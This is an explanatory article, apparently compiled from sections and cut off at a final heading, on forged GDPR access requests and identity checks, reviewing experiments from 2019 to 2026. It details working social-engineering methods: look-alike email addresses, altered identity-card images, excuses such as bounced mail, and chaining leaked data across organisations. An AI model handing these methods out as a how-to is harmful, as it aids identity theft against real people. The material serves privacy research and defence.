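# Data-subject rights as an attack surface: forged requests, cloned voices and faces, and identity checks

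## Data-subject rights and the problem of knowing who is asking

Data-subject rights are the legal powers that let people see, correct, delete or move the data that organisations hold about them. In privacy law, the *data subject* is the living person the personal data is about, and the *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data and must answer requests about it. The rights belong to the data subject, but the controller usually has contact with that person only by email, letter or telephone. A *forged request* is one sent in a person's name by someone else without that person's authority.

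Pavur and Knerr's *GDPArrrrr* (2019) describes a forged request that worked. Casey Knerr, a security consultant, agreed to play the victim and took no direct part. The experimenters opened a Gmail account whose address combined her first name, middle initial and surname, and used it to send a template letter to many organisations, including a large education company. The letter requested everything the recipient stored about her, listed her email addresses and telephone number to help staff find her records, and noted that the law allows one month for a reply. The company sent back her full US Social Security number, which American lenders and agencies use to tell people apart, without asking for any proof of identity. Knerr had consented to the simulation, but the company had no way of knowing that.

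### The rights and the rules for answering them

The letter relied on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied since May 2018. Four of its rights are useful to a forger.

Under the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR, a person may ask a controller whether it processes data about them and, if it does, get a copy. The controller must also state the purposes of the processing, the recipients of the data, the planned storage period and, if it got the data from someone else, whatever it knows about the source. A request made under this right is called an *access request*.

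Article 16 of the GDPR requires a controller to correct inaccurate personal data and complete incomplete data when the person asks. Article 17 lets a person have data deleted by making an *erasure request*, but only on certain grounds, for instance that the controller no longer needs the data or that the person has withdrawn the consent on which the processing rested. The controller may keep what it needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. Under Article 19, a controller that corrects or erases data must also tell everyone to whom it has disclosed them, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, so one successful forged request can affect data held by organisations that never received it.

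The right to portability in Article 20 is narrower than the right of access. It covers only data that the person provided and that the controller processes by automated means under consent or a contract. The person can get the data in a machine-readable format and, where technically feasible, have the controller send it directly to another controller.

The United Kingdom kept the regulation in its own law after leaving the EU, with the same article numbers for these rights. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents comparable rights to know, correct and delete, and allows businesses 45 days to respond instead of a month.

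Article 12 governs how a controller must handle these requests. The controller must respond without undue delay and within one month of receipt. It may take two further months if the requests are complex or numerous, but must explain why within the first month. It normally may not charge a fee. If a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", the controller may charge a reasonable fee or refuse, but it bears the burden of proving that the request qualifies. Article 12(2) also requires the controller to facilitate the exercise of these rights.

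The regulation covers identity only briefly. Under Article 12(6), a controller that has "reasonable doubts concerning the identity" of the requester may ask for the additional information necessary to confirm it. Recital 64 goes a little further (a recital is an explanatory paragraph in a law's preamble that helps in interpreting the articles but is not itself a rule). Under the text reproduced in gdpr-info.eu's *Recital 64 Identity Verification*, the controller should use "all reasonable measures" to verify a person who requests access, but should not keep personal data solely to be able to react to potential requests. These two demands are awkward to combine, because the controller has to check properly using only what it already holds for some other reason or can fairly ask for when the request arrives. That is easy enough for a shop whose customers have accounts and passwords, but a data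 broker, which trades in information about people who have never heard of it, has nothing comparable.

Since 5 February 2026, Article 12 of the UK GDPR has allowed a controller with reasonable doubts about a requester's identity to delay dealing with the request until it has confirmed who they are. Under the new Article 12A, the one-month response period begins only when the controller receives the identity information. Article 12 of the EU GDPR has no such provision, which leaves the question to regulators' guidance.

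The power to refuse "unfounded or excessive" requests does little against forgery, because it limits what a genuine data subject may ask for. A stranger has no right of access to Knerr's data, so a controller that turns a stranger away breaks no rule. But the controller cannot tell the stranger from Knerr, and wrongly refusing her would be a breach. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a negotiating draft that would amend the GDPR, would not solve this problem. It spells out when a request counts as abusive, but it defines abuse by the real person's motives, such as provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation. The current text of the GDPR still applies. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* in October 2026 that the European Parliament had yet to settle its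 own position.

### Why the rights form an attack surface

In computer security, an *attack surface* is all the points at which an outsider can try to get data out of a system or change what is in it, including login pages and the staff who answer the telephone. Organisations normally shrink their attack surface by closing whatever they do not need. They cannot close the channel for rights requests, because the law requires them to accept these requests and make the process easy.

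A successful forged access request gets the controller's own staff to search the files, gather the results and send them in a common electronic format, whereas an intruder who breaks into a database has to find a flaw, avoid detection and make sense of raw tables. Pavur and Knerr describe the result of such a request as "complete access to an individual's entire data profile" with the organisation. Singh and Cobbe (2019) make a similar observation from the defender's side in *The security implications of data subject rights*. A copy of someone's social media data can include deleted messages and blocked contacts that ordinary use of the account would not reveal, so even a thief who already has the password can learn more by filing a request.

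The forger also needs little pretext. Social engineering, which means obtaining data by deceiving people instead of machines, usually depends on an invented emergency. Pavur and Knerr point out that a rights request already comes with a legal deadline, a reason for asking and the fear of a fine. Afterwards the controller's records show a request that staff answered on time, and the victim may notice nothing. Sending the data to a forger is still legally a security failure because, as Singh and Cobbe stress, answering a rights request is a form of processing with the same security duties as any other.

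### Identification, authentication and authorisation

People tend to use "verifying identity" for three separate tasks, and a good many mistakes come from doing one and taking it for another.

*Identification* means finding which record, if any, belongs to the person named in the request. A common name may match dozens of customers, and a date of birth or an address narrows them down. Sometimes searching doesn't help, because the controller stores its data under a device number and does not know whose device it is. Article 11 of the GDPR does not oblige such a controller to collect more data just to identify the person, but Singh and Cobbe note that it must not refuse extra information the person offers.

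*Authentication* means establishing that the requester is the person they claim to be. The email addresses and telephone number in the Knerr letter were enough for identification, since any clerk could have used them to find the right file. But they were not evidence that Knerr had written the letter, because a stranger could guess them or find them online. The education company found the record and, in effect, treated that as proof of who was asking. The Council's draft makes the same distinction for biometric data, meaning measurements of the body such as face or fingerprint templates. In the draft, identification means searching a whole database for a match to one person's data, and authentication means comparing that data only with the data of the person the requester claims to be.

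Singh and Cobbe recommend also checking, in some settings, that the authenticated person actually made the request. Someone who picks up an unlocked phone, or sits down at a shared computer with a session still open, could make a request from another person's account. A confirmation link sent to the registered email address catches many such cases, but not if the unlocked phone also gives access to the mailbox.

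*Authorisation* concerns whether a representative may act for the data subject. Solicitors, relatives and claims companies all send requests for other people, usually with a signed letter of authority. Proof that someone is a solicitor does not show that the data subject is their client. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, published *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (2026) in November. The guidance advises controllers that suspect a letter of authority is AI-generated to contact the data subject directly.

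### Four kinds of proof

*Proof of knowledge* means showing that one knows facts about the person. Its strength depends on who else knows them. A *generic identifier* is a fact that many organisations hold about a person, such as a date of birth or home address, so anyone who obtains it from one organisation can use it with the others. An *organisation-specific identifier* is a fact known only to the person and one organisation, such as a customer number or the amount of the last invoice. Some of the companies that Pavur and Knerr wrote to asked for such facts, including the last shop the customer had visited and the date she had opened her account.

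*Proof of possession* means showing control of something already tied to the person, such as by replying from the email address on file or logging in to the account. It takes the real customer almost no effort and gives the controller no new data to protect. Singh and Cobbe argue that where an ordinary login exists, a rights request should face a check at least as strong. The method fails when an attacker has taken over the mailbox or account, and it cannot be used where no account ever existed.

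Controllers usually fall back on documents. A passport is good evidence of identity because a government issued it and the booklet is hard to counterfeit. A controller that accepts a scan by email loses most of the protection against counterfeiting and can seldom check with the issuer. It may also have nothing to compare the document with. If an online shop knows a customer's name and delivery address, a passport scan shows only that the sender has a picture of a passport in that name. Weaker documents, such as a bank statement or a postmarked envelope, do little more than link a name to an address.

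A controller also needs something to compare a face or voice with. A bank may have recorded a customer's voice when they enrolled, but most controllers have no such recording, and they compare a face on a video call with the photograph on an identity document. That check relies on the document being genuine. A forger who has put their own photograph into a passport in Knerr's name will match it without imitating Knerr. Under Article 12(1) of the GDPR, a controller may give the information orally if the data subject asks for that, but only when the person's identity "is proven by other means".

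### False acceptance and false rejection

Any of these checks can fail by letting an impostor through (*false acceptance*) or by turning the real person away (*false rejection*). The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors' attempts that succeed, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that fail.

The difference matters because forged requests are probably rare beside real ones. Suppose a controller receives 10,000 genuine requests and 10 forged ones in a year, and its identity check has a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 2% (the figures are invented). On average, it gives one person's data to an impostor that year and turns away 200 people who were entitled to an answer. A stricter check that halved the first rate and doubled the second would prevent an average of one wrongful disclosure every two years, but would turn away 200 more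 genuine requesters every year.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. A person whom the controller wrongly refuses can offer other evidence or complain to the regulator, but data disclosed to the wrong person cannot be recalled, and Singh and Cobbe warn that a wrongly executed erasure may do irrevocable damage. However, a controller's count of refusals understates the harm to legitimate requesters, since some people give up when asked for a passport scan and are never recorded as rejected.

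### Synthetic identity

Discussions of AI and fraud use "synthetic identity" for three things that defeat different checks. Strictly, a *synthetic identity* is an invented person assembled from real and made-up details, such as a false name with a real address and somebody else's national identification number. Such a person gets past account-opening checks. A forged document is false evidence that can support a claim to be either an invented person or a real one. A *cloned voice* or *cloned face* is machine-generated speech or video that imitates a particular living person, and it works against a controller that relies on hearing or seeing them. A single fraud can combine a forged document with a cloned face, but an invented person has no original to clone.

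A harder case arises when a fraudster opens an account at a lender under an invented name and, months later, sends an access request from the email address on file. Proof of possession correctly succeeds, because the sender is the person who opened the account. The request also does not meet the definition of a forged request, because the fraudster is not using a real person's name. Much of the file, such as the payments and login times, concerns the fraudster, who is a living person and arguably the data subject for those entries despite the false name.

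The answer changes if the lender has added to the file. If it looked up the national identification number with a credit agency and stored the address history that came back, that history belongs to the number's real owner, and sending it out would do the same harm as answering a forged request. Under Article 15(4) of the GDPR, a copy must not adversely affect the rights of others, so the lender has a reason to withhold those entries if it notices that they concern someone else. An erasure request from the same email address would instead risk the loss of evidence, which the exception for legal claims in Article 17 would help prevent.

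The real owner of the number is in the worst position. If they discover the account and request their data, their name and date of birth will not match the file, they will have no login, and their genuine passport will seem to show that they are the wrong person. A lender that checks carefully is therefore likely to reject the only honest party in the case.

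## Experiments with forged access requests, 2019 to 2022

Between 2019 and 2022, four research teams published five experiments in which they sent forged access requests to real organisations and recorded the responses. One team repeated its test after two years. The teams impersonated their own members or colleagues who had agreed to take part. Consent kept the work legal but also limited its size, and no experiment used more than five victims.

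### Public facts and an email account

Pavur and Knerr tested what the weakest plausible attacker could get. Their attacker started with only Knerr's name and the contact details in the template letter. He could send emails and, in principle, fake simple documents such as a postmarked envelope. For legal reasons, they did not fake anything. When an organisation asked for a simple document of this kind, they sent a genuine one with most of the contents blacked out, to see what a forgery would have achieved.

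They wrote to about 150 organisations in two waves of 75, and added details from the first wave's replies to the letters in the second. They had no formal sampling method and chose well-known names, mostly ones doing business in the United States and Britain. Of the 150, 83 turned out to hold data on Knerr. In their slides for the Black Hat security conference, Pavur and Knerr divide the 83 as follows:

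- 24%, or about 20 organisations, sent her data without verifying who was asking.
- 16% (15% in the paper) asked only for proof that the pair thought easy to steal or forge, such as a signed statement or a device identifier.
- 39% insisted on strong proof, such as a login or an email from the registered address.
- 13% ignored the request.
- 5% replied that they held no data, which was wrong.
- 3% misread the letter and deleted her account.

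The replies contained more than 60 items of personal data, counting each type of data from one organisation as one item, so a list of 15 internet addresses from a single company counts once. Most items were moderately useful to a thief, such as a complete record of several years of rail journeys, but a few were much more useful. The attacker obtained ten digits of Knerr's payment card number, its expiry date, the issuing bank and her postcode. A threat intelligence firm, which collects stolen data to warn its clients, sent usernames and passwords that had leaked in old breaches. Knerr had never heard of the firm. The passwords still worked on at least ten of her accounts, including an online bank.

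Non-profits and organisations with 100 to 1,000 employees accounted for around 70% of the mishandled requests. The largest companies mostly did well, and the smallest tended not to reply. Pavur and Knerr suggest that the most exposed organisations are those big enough to worry about the GDPR but too small to have spent much on complying with it. They say their sample is too small to confirm this.

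### Altered identity cards

In *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR "Right of Access"* (2019), Di Martino, Robyns and colleagues gave their attackers more information and more methods. The team, based at Hasselt University in Belgium, ran its experiment from October 2018 to March 2019. Two co-authors listed 55 organisations that held data on them, and the other co-authors impersonated those two. The attackers knew each victim's name, email address, home address and one social media profile, all of which was public except the home address. They could also disguise an email address, alter an image of an identity card and argue with staff.

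Fourteen of the 55 organisations released data only through a web page behind the customer's login, and none of them leaked anything. The other 41 handled requests by hand. Four of them never answered, and 15 sent personal data to the attacker, including bank transactions, browsing histories and time-stamped GPS locations. Three of the 15 also mixed up records, either by including data on someone with a similar name or by linking a new account to an older one because the name and date of birth matched. Stricter authentication would not necessarily prevent these identification errors.

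Thirteen organisations asked for a picture of the victim's national identity card. The attackers changed the name, photograph and date of birth on an image of another card. Seven organisations accepted it, and the other six also asked for something the attackers could not supply. Eleven of the 13 had told requesters to black out the sensitive numbers, which is good privacy practice because the controller doesn't need them. But this leaves staff with a name, a face and a birthday to check, and a stranger may find all three on social media. Di Martino and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had compared the photograph with one on file. About half of the 15 leaks depended on the altered card.

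Bufalieri, La Morgia and colleagues at Sapienza University in Rome tested the same weakness without forging anything in *GDPR: When the Right to Access Personal Data Becomes a Threat* (2020). They found 33 controllers that asked for an identity document, and went back to 25 of them with a genuine one belonging to a member of the team. They had blacked out everything except the name and date of birth and heavily pixelated the image. Twenty-one controllers accepted it. The other four objected to the blacking-out, then accepted an equally pixelated image with nothing blacked out. The results suggest that these controllers had no way to tell a real document from a fake, since a competent forgery would have looked better than the images they accepted. They do not give a success rate for forgeries, because the document was real and belonged to the person asking.

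The 39% of Pavur and Knerr's organisations that insisted on strong proof included some that asked for a passport or other government document, which the pair never tried to fake. Given both results, some of these organisations would probably have been fooled by the Hasselt attackers.

### Look-alike addresses and letters

The identity-card test was part of a much larger survey. Bufalieri and colleagues opened accounts on popular websites around the world, used them for a while, and then sent 326 genuine access requests. They got data back from 212 controllers. In 51 cases the controller had asked for nothing beyond a request from the registered email address, and the researchers targeted these 51 in the attack phase.

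The researchers created an email address that differed from the victim's by one letter and used it to openly request the data held under the victim's address. Of the 51 controllers, 19 sent the data. At least ten of the 19 must have noticed the mismatch, because they first replied that they held nothing under the new address, then sent the data once the attacker explained that the request concerned a different one. One controller also changed the account's login to the attacker's address.

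Most of the controllers that did not disclose data used a channel the customer already controlled. Ten told the requester to write from the original address, five sent a confirmation message to it, and two required a request from inside the account. Of the rest, six asked for an identity document, three asked questions, five did not reply, and one deleted the victim's account.

The Hasselt team had earlier compared three ways of disguising an email address, on five organisations each. The crudest, which used the victim's name at a different email provider, got replies from all five. One of the two more technical disguises got four replies and the other got one. Some attempts failed because staff retyped the address correctly or a ticketing system dropped the hidden part of the message, rather than through vigilance.

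Requests on paper seem to get even less scrutiny. For *GDPiRated* (2019), Cagnazzo, Holz and Pohlmann sent requests with false return addresses in 2018, by email and by letter, to municipal, healthcare and other providers that handle sensitive data. They used only their own data and kept the study small because of what the providers might send back. They found that organisations handling letters were worse at verifying the requester's identity.

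Bufalieri and colleagues report that the attack in that study worked on 10 of 14 German companies. They also describe a step that made it stronger, in which the attackers first wrote from a look-alike address to update the victim's details, then made the access request from the same address some days later. If a company has already accepted the new address as the customer's, comparing the request with the address on file will not expose the forgery.

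### Two years after a warning

The Hasselt team told each of the 15 organisations that had leaked data what had happened and how to prevent it. The team's main advice was to deal only with the email address on file. Failing that, it advised telephoning the number on file or asking for private facts from the customer's record.

In *Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR 'Right Of Access' Policies*, Di Martino, Meers and colleagues (2022) repeated their earlier experiment with 40 of the original 55 organisations. One had gone bankrupt, and they excluded the 14 with automated systems. Five university employees agreed to be impersonated. Each controlled the false mailbox set up in their own name and blacked out the personal data in any reply before the researchers saw it.

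This time the attackers sent registered letters instead of emails, so that an organisation could not pass the test merely by recognising the earlier trick. They enclosed an altered identity-card image, claimed that emails from the customer's usual address had been bouncing, and asked for a reply at a new one. The letters went out in December 2020 and the correspondence ended in April 2021.

Seventeen organisations sent personal data to the attacker, compared with 15 in 2019. Another 17 withstood the attack, three did not respond, and three could not be classified, for instance because the letter was lost in the post. One leak contained GPS coordinates and routes going back more than three years. Eight organisations leaked in both years, so just over half of the 15 that had received a warning were still vulnerable. Nine leaked for the first time: three that had ignored the 2019 request and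 six that had withstood it. Seven had leaked only in 2019, but the researchers attribute the improvement to a better policy in only four of those cases.

The rise from 15 to 17 is weak evidence that things got worse, because the attackers had changed their method, story and victims, and many staff were working from home during the pandemic. These changes explain the eight repeat failures less easily. A controller that had adopted the main advice would have sent nothing to the new address, however persuasive the letter.

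Nine of the 15 organisations had replied to the first warning that they would take the suggestions into account, but six of those nine leaked personal data again. After the second experiment, one organisation said that this had been its first access request, although the same team had sent it one in 2019.

The researchers also interviewed data protection officers, the staff responsible for compliance, at three organisations that had not leaked data in 2021. One company with revenue above €4 billion had leaked data in 2019. After the warning it took outside legal advice, appointed a data protection officer, and began telephoning customers and asking for details from their records. Another, with more than nine million customers, had no budget for large changes but began checking email addresses more carefully. It still required a copy of an identity card, although it had no tools to verify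 one. Only one or two of the 55 to 75 requests it received each year came by post, and staff's lack of practice with letters may help explain why forged ones work.

### Comparing the results

The experiments produced success rates from 13% to 71%, depending on which organisations one counts.

| Experiment | Fieldwork | Victims | Organisations tested | Sent data to the attacker | Attacker's means |
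|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavur and Knerr | Published 2019 | 1 | About 150, of which 83 held data | About 20 (24% of 83, 13% of 150) | Email, public facts, excuses |
| Di Martino and colleagues (2019) | Oct 2018 to Mar 2019 | 2 | 55, of which 41 worked by hand | 15 (27% of 55, 37% of 41) | Disguised email, altered card, excuses |
| Cagnazzo and colleagues | 2018 | The authors | 14 | 10 (71%) | Email and letters, advance change of details |
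| Bufalieri and colleagues | 2019 | The authors | 51 with light checks | 19 (37%) | Look-alike email address |
| Di Martino and colleagues (2022) | Dec 2020 to Apr 2021 | 5 | 40 that worked by hand | 17 (43%) | Registered letter, altered card, excuses |

Pavur and Knerr's 24% is the figure people misquote most often. It describes the risk to a person whose data an organisation holds. ITPro's *Researcher exploits GDPR rules to uncover partner's data* reported it as roughly one in four "of the targeted firms", and the lawyer Lindsey Tonsager applied it in August 2019 to all the companies surveyed. Bufalieri and colleagues made the same mistake. An attacker who writes to organisations without knowing whether they hold the person's data should expect a rate nearer 13%, because nearly half of them will have nothing to send.

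Bufalieri and colleagues' success rate also depends on which controllers are counted. Their 19 disclosures are 37% of the 51 controllers attacked, but only 9% of the 212 that had answered a genuine request. The team picked the 51 for their light checks, so the 37% is weak evidence of the rate among popular websites in general. *SoK: The Gap Between Data Rights Ideals and Reality* (2023) puts success rates at approximately 30% to 70%, a range that mixes hand-picked targets with broader samples. The top of that range apparently comes from the 10 successes among 14 German companies.

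The meaning of "vulnerable" also varies between studies. The Hasselt team counted an organisation as vulnerable only if data reached the attacker. If staff believed the forged request but sent the file to the real customer's address out of habit, the organisation counted as safe. Pavur and Knerr's 16% with weak proof rests on their judgement of what a forger could have managed. Bufalieri and colleagues found flaws in 50.4% of the controllers that handled their requests. That figure includes controllers that sent data to the right person in an unprotected email, which is careless but does not involve impersonation.

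A fairer comparison counts only organisations that held data and assumes the attacker can fake documents. Adding the weak-proof group to those that disclosed outright gives about 40% for Pavur and Knerr, against 37% and 43% for the organisations that handled requests by hand in the two Hasselt experiments. The figures may agree partly by luck, since the samples differ and the 40% still includes some organisations that used logins. But a stranger willing to make a modest effort would probably have obtained data from a large minority of such organisations.

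Smaller differences between the studies mean very little, because each organisation usually faced one request about one person, and a different employee might have decided otherwise. For example, the Hasselt team obtained data from four of the five financial firms it wrote to in 2019, while Pavur and Knerr thought banks and airlines were less vulnerable than most organisations.

Consent biases the results in both directions. The Belgian victims told the attackers which organisations held their data, which a real impostor would have had to find out. But Pavur and Knerr did not use forgery or telephone impersonation, limits that a criminal would ignore.

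### Excuses, deadlines and the fear of fines

Many controllers asked for good proof of identity and then waived it. In 2019 the Hasselt attackers persuaded eight of the 41 organisations that handled requests manually to depart from their standard procedure. The most effective excuse was that the customer had lost access to the email address on file. Five organisations accepted it, but only one then sent the data without another check. Three asked instead for details from the customer's record, which the attackers did not have, and one accepted an identity card but still required a login to download the file. Accepting the excuse did little harm where the alternative check was as strong as the original.

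In two even simpler cases, the attackers withheld the information they were asked for. One organisation requested a product's serial number, which the attackers left out of their reply without explanation, and it sent the data anyway. Another requested a national identification number and gave way when they withheld it "due to privacy concerns", a proper objection from a genuine customer. The researchers suspect that both organisations wanted to keep a customer happy.

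Pavur and Knerr also got past identity checks. A gaming company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue asked them to log in, but sent the data when they said they had forgotten the password. A British rail operator first asked for a copy of a passport, then accepted a postmarked envelope instead. A cybersecurity company accepted a bank statement that showed only a name and address.

In the 2021 retest, one organisation insisted on a login. The attackers had no password, so they asked to cancel the request. The organisation replied that the data was ready and offered to send it, and the attackers accepted.

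Pavur and Knerr designed their letter to make refusal feel risky. They kept the request broad, so that it would be hard to answer within a month, and asked whether the organisation had ever exposed the person's data in a breach, as someone preparing a complaint might. They offered to send identity documents only through a secure website. Many smaller organisations have no such site, so they would have to build one quickly, insist on insecure email or accept less proof.

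It is unclear how much the deadline and the threat of fines contributed, because none of the teams sent a milder letter to a comparable group of organisations. There is more direct evidence that excuses worked, because organisations dropped a check straight after hearing one. Pressure was not always necessary, since Bufalieri and colleagues got 19 disclosures using a plain request and a misspelt address. Staff at those controllers may simply have been trying to help.

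### Which proofs held

For their 2022 paper, Di Martino and colleagues counted what organisations had asked for in four of the five experiments. In the table below, the figure in brackets is the share of all organisations that the attackers persuaded to drop or bypass the check.

| Proof | Pavur and Knerr (first 75) | Di Martino and colleagues (2019) | Bufalieri and colleagues | Di Martino and colleagues (2022) |
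|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account login | 15% | 33% (2%) | 21% | 36% (2%) |
| Access to the email on file | 15% | 31% (4%) | 16% (6%) | 22% (5%) |
| Facts from the customer's record | 7% | 16% (2%) | 6% | 22% (2%) |
| Copy of identity card or passport | 13% | 24% | 10% | Not counted |
| Telephone call to the customer | 1% | 5% | 1% | 2% |

In the 2022 column, about 20 organisations asked the requester to log in, and one complied with the forged request anyway. About 12 asked for proof of access to the registered mailbox, and three complied without it. About 12 asked for facts from the customer's record, and one complied without them.

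Logins and checks on the email address on file worked best. An attacker with neither the password nor access to the mailbox rarely got past them unless staff made an exception. The automated login pages leaked nothing and involved no employee an attacker could persuade, but this result is partly due to the study design, because the researchers never tried to steal a password. Where an employee applied the login rule, as at the gaming company, an attacker could get around it with an excuse.

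Looking at the sender's address is a weak check for email requests, as the 19 disclosures to a look-alike address show, and attackers can also falsify the address. Sending a code to the address on file and waiting for the reply is much stronger, as is sending the data only to that address. Five organisations that had used one of these stronger checks in 2019 waived it in 2021 and sent the data to the attacker's address after reading the story about bounced emails.

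Telephone calls and questions about the customer's record also worked well as identity checks, though few organisations used calls. Two organisations that had leaked data or otherwise failed the test in 2019 passed the retest by adopting one of these checks. However, one organisation in the 2019 experiment asked for information that anyone could read on the customer's public page.

The researchers disagree about identity documents. Pavur and Knerr recommend asking for government-issued photo identification when a controller has no login or email address to check against, and using an outside specialist if the controller cannot verify the document itself. Di Martino and colleagues (2022) call a photocopied identity card "an objectively weak method". Their position is better tested, because they and the Rome team tried such copies on real organisations and Pavur and Knerr did not.

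In the 2021 retest, two organisations encrypted the victim's data but sent both the file and its password to the false address, so the encryption did not protect the data.

### The age of the evidence

The newest correspondence in these five experiments dates from April 2021, more than five and a half years ago. The attackers altered their identity cards with ordinary image-editing software, and none used a cloned voice or face. *From Shield to Sword*, a larger experiment with 718 forged requests, appeared later, but its fieldwork ran from November 2020 to February 2021.

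Later studies of access requests have mostly examined whether genuine users get proper answers. Pöhn and Gruschka (2025), in *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, compared the data that major online services returned in 2018 and 2023. *Needle in the Haystack* (2023) describes requests by one real and one artificial user. Nobody appears to have published an impersonation test with newer fieldwork, so it is unknown whether controllers have improved since 2021. The review *SoK: Technical Implementation and Human Impact of Internet Privacy Regulations* (2023) reports that around half of vulnerable organisations were still vulnerable years later. That matches the eight of 15 in the Belgian retest, which is too small a sample to support a general rule.

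There also seems to be no published test of this kind under US law. Pavur and Knerr wrote to American companies, but under the GDPR, and four large ones replied that it did not apply to them. The main Californian studies have measured compliance. For *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025), one researcher made genuine access requests to the data brokers on California's official register, and 43% never answered. For *Let My Data Go* (van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues, 2026), a team from the same university sent the brokers deletion requests and demands to stop selling data in late 2025. The team used the names of two invented people to avoid affecting anyone real. Brokers hold no data on invented people, so the study cannot show whether a broker would give a real person's data to an impostor.

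Such a test would be informative in California, because its rules are more specific than the GDPR's. Before releasing specific pieces of personal data to someone without an account, a business must match at least three reliable details from the requester against its own records and obtain a signed declaration under penalty of perjury. Pavur and Knerr classed a signed statement as weak proof, and an impostor may already know three details about the victim. Nobody has published a count of how often an impostor could pass these checks.

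## How forged requests to many organisations add up

Most of the earlier experiments judged each organisation separately, but an impostor who writes to many organisations about the same person can combine their replies. *Chaining* means using data from one organisation to pass the identity check of the next. *Enumeration* means finding out which organisations hold data on a person from their replies, including "we hold nothing". Pavur and Knerr did some of both. They used details obtained from their first wave of letters in the second, and they learned from about two-thirds of the organisations that replied whether Knerr had used their services. Some of these were online dating services, where a person may want to hide that they have an account at all.

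*From Shield to Sword*, published in February 2026 by Alexander Gladis, Torsten-Oliver Salge, David Antons and Nicole Hartwich, reports a larger experiment that used the two techniques. The attackers sent 718 forged access requests about three people. The fieldwork took place in the same winter as the Belgian retest.

### Six novices and three volunteers

The six attackers had no practical experience of social engineering and had never met the victims. They started with each victim's name and workplace, spent a week searching public sources, and then went through three rounds of about 33 days each. They chose which organisations to write to.

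The researchers picked victims who differed in how carefully they guarded their data. Victim A is a university professor with a detailed public CV who gives real details when signing up to websites. Victim B, a research associate, also uses real details but keeps most social media private. Victim C is a research associate with cybersecurity skills who uses pseudonyms and several email addresses, and tells companies to erase the data once the relationship ends.

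To keep the experiment legal, each victim opened a webmail account in their own name. At the start of each round, the attackers had 24 hours to write draft requests in that account. The victim then changed the password, sent the drafts unaltered, and waited a month for replies. Before letting the attackers back in, the victim could delete any reply, which happened only once, in the final round. Formally, the real data subject therefore sent every request and received every reply.

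The rules barred the attackers from forging documents, impersonating the victim by phone or intercepting post, and the monthly rounds slowed their correspondence. The researchers therefore treat their results as a lower bound on what a criminal could achieve.

### Victim B, round by round

In the first week of searching, the attackers found B's year of birth but not the full date or a home address. They knew which school B had attended, but they put off writing to it because they expected to fail an identity check. In the first round they sent 26 requests, mostly to organisations that someone in B's line of work might use, such as railways and business hotels. One hotel chain sent them B's home address and entire booking history.

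In the second round the attackers sent 126 requests, using what they had learned, and got six major leaks. These included B's date of birth, mobile number and bank account number, each of which the attackers could check because more than one organisation had disclosed it. In one leak, an automobile association with millions of members emailed an encrypted file and explained that the password was B's date of birth. There are fewer than 45,000 dates between 1900 and 2020, and the attackers' program tried them all within milliseconds. The successful guess opened the file and confirmed the date of birth.

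One of B's former insurers was more careful at first and posted the data to the address on file. B had moved, so the letter came back. The employee in charge, trying to be helpful, then emailed everything to the attackers, unencrypted and without any proof of identity.

In the third round the attackers wrote to 54 more organisations. One, an international car rental company that had already leaked A's data, sent B's place of birth, identity card number and driving licence number. The attackers also felt ready to approach the school, which disclosed B's grades, religion and family details. A public photograph showed B wearing glasses, so they wrote to optician chains too. One chain sent B's eye measurements and purchase history, although it could have checked the request using the email address or telephone number it had for B.

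Only some of this was chaining. The attackers approached the school because of what they had collected earlier, but they had found the car rental company's weakness through a different victim, and they guessed the optician from a photograph. The experiment also had no comparison group of later requests written without the newly learned details. The researchers report that B's requests produced at least one leak in 26, six in 126 and three in 54, or roughly 4%, 5% and 6%. This rise is too small to show that chaining made each request more likely to succeed.

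The researchers offer more evidence for chaining. They noticed thresholds beyond which many more organisations were able and willing to process a request. Once the attackers had a person's home address, email address and telephone number, most organisations could find the right record. Finding the record doesn't authenticate the requester, but many organisations then did little authentication. The chain relied on generic identifiers like these, because other organisations couldn't check customer numbers or purchase histories, which were therefore of little use in later requests.

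### What caution did for Victim C

The table shows when the attackers learned each identifier. "Given" means they started with it, "public" means they found it in the first week, and a number is the round in which they got it.

| Identifier | Victim A | Victim B | Victim C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Given | Given | Given |
| Workplace | Given | Given | Given |
| Work email address | Public | Public | Public |
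| Work telephone number | Public | Public | Public |
| Home address | Public | 1 | 2 |
| Date of birth | Public | 2 (year public) | 3 |
| Place of birth | Public | 3 | Never |
| Personal email address | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Personal telephone number | 2 | 2 | Never |
| Bank account number | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| National identity card number | 2 | 3 | Never |
| Driving licence number | 2 | 3 | Never |

C's precautions worked well at first. In the first round the attackers sent 99 requests about C, mainly to airlines, supermarket chains and other businesses that serve almost everyone, and no one leaked any data. Several organisations that held data on C denied having any. The researchers suspect that staff searched by email address, and the attackers did not yet know the address C had used. C's former school asked for a scan of an identity card, unlike A's and B's schools.

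In the second round, a local energy provider near C's workplace sent the attackers C's home address, personal email address, bank account number and electricity bills. Only the name in the request matched the provider's records. The provider could have asked for the customer number and a figure from the latest bill. An outside data protection officer who specialised in GDPR compliance handled the request.

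Most of the 21 organisations in the third round had already been careless with the other victims, but those organisations held no data on C. A video game retailer disclosed C's date of birth without any check and added the attackers' email address to C's customer account, so the attackers could have passed a later check of the email address on file.

By the end, the attackers knew C's home address, date of birth and bank account number. The researchers point out that a criminal could have used any of the three victims' bank details to buy goods online by direct debit. C's caution kept the home address and date of birth from leaking for a few more rounds, but C's bank account number leaked in round two, as it did for the other two victims.

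Four identifiers never leaked for C. The researchers expect that more rounds would have exposed them too, but this is a projection. C's pseudonyms had permanently reduced the number of organisations that had anything to disclose. They could not help with companies that needed C's real name and bank details, and one careless company of that kind was enough for a leak.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

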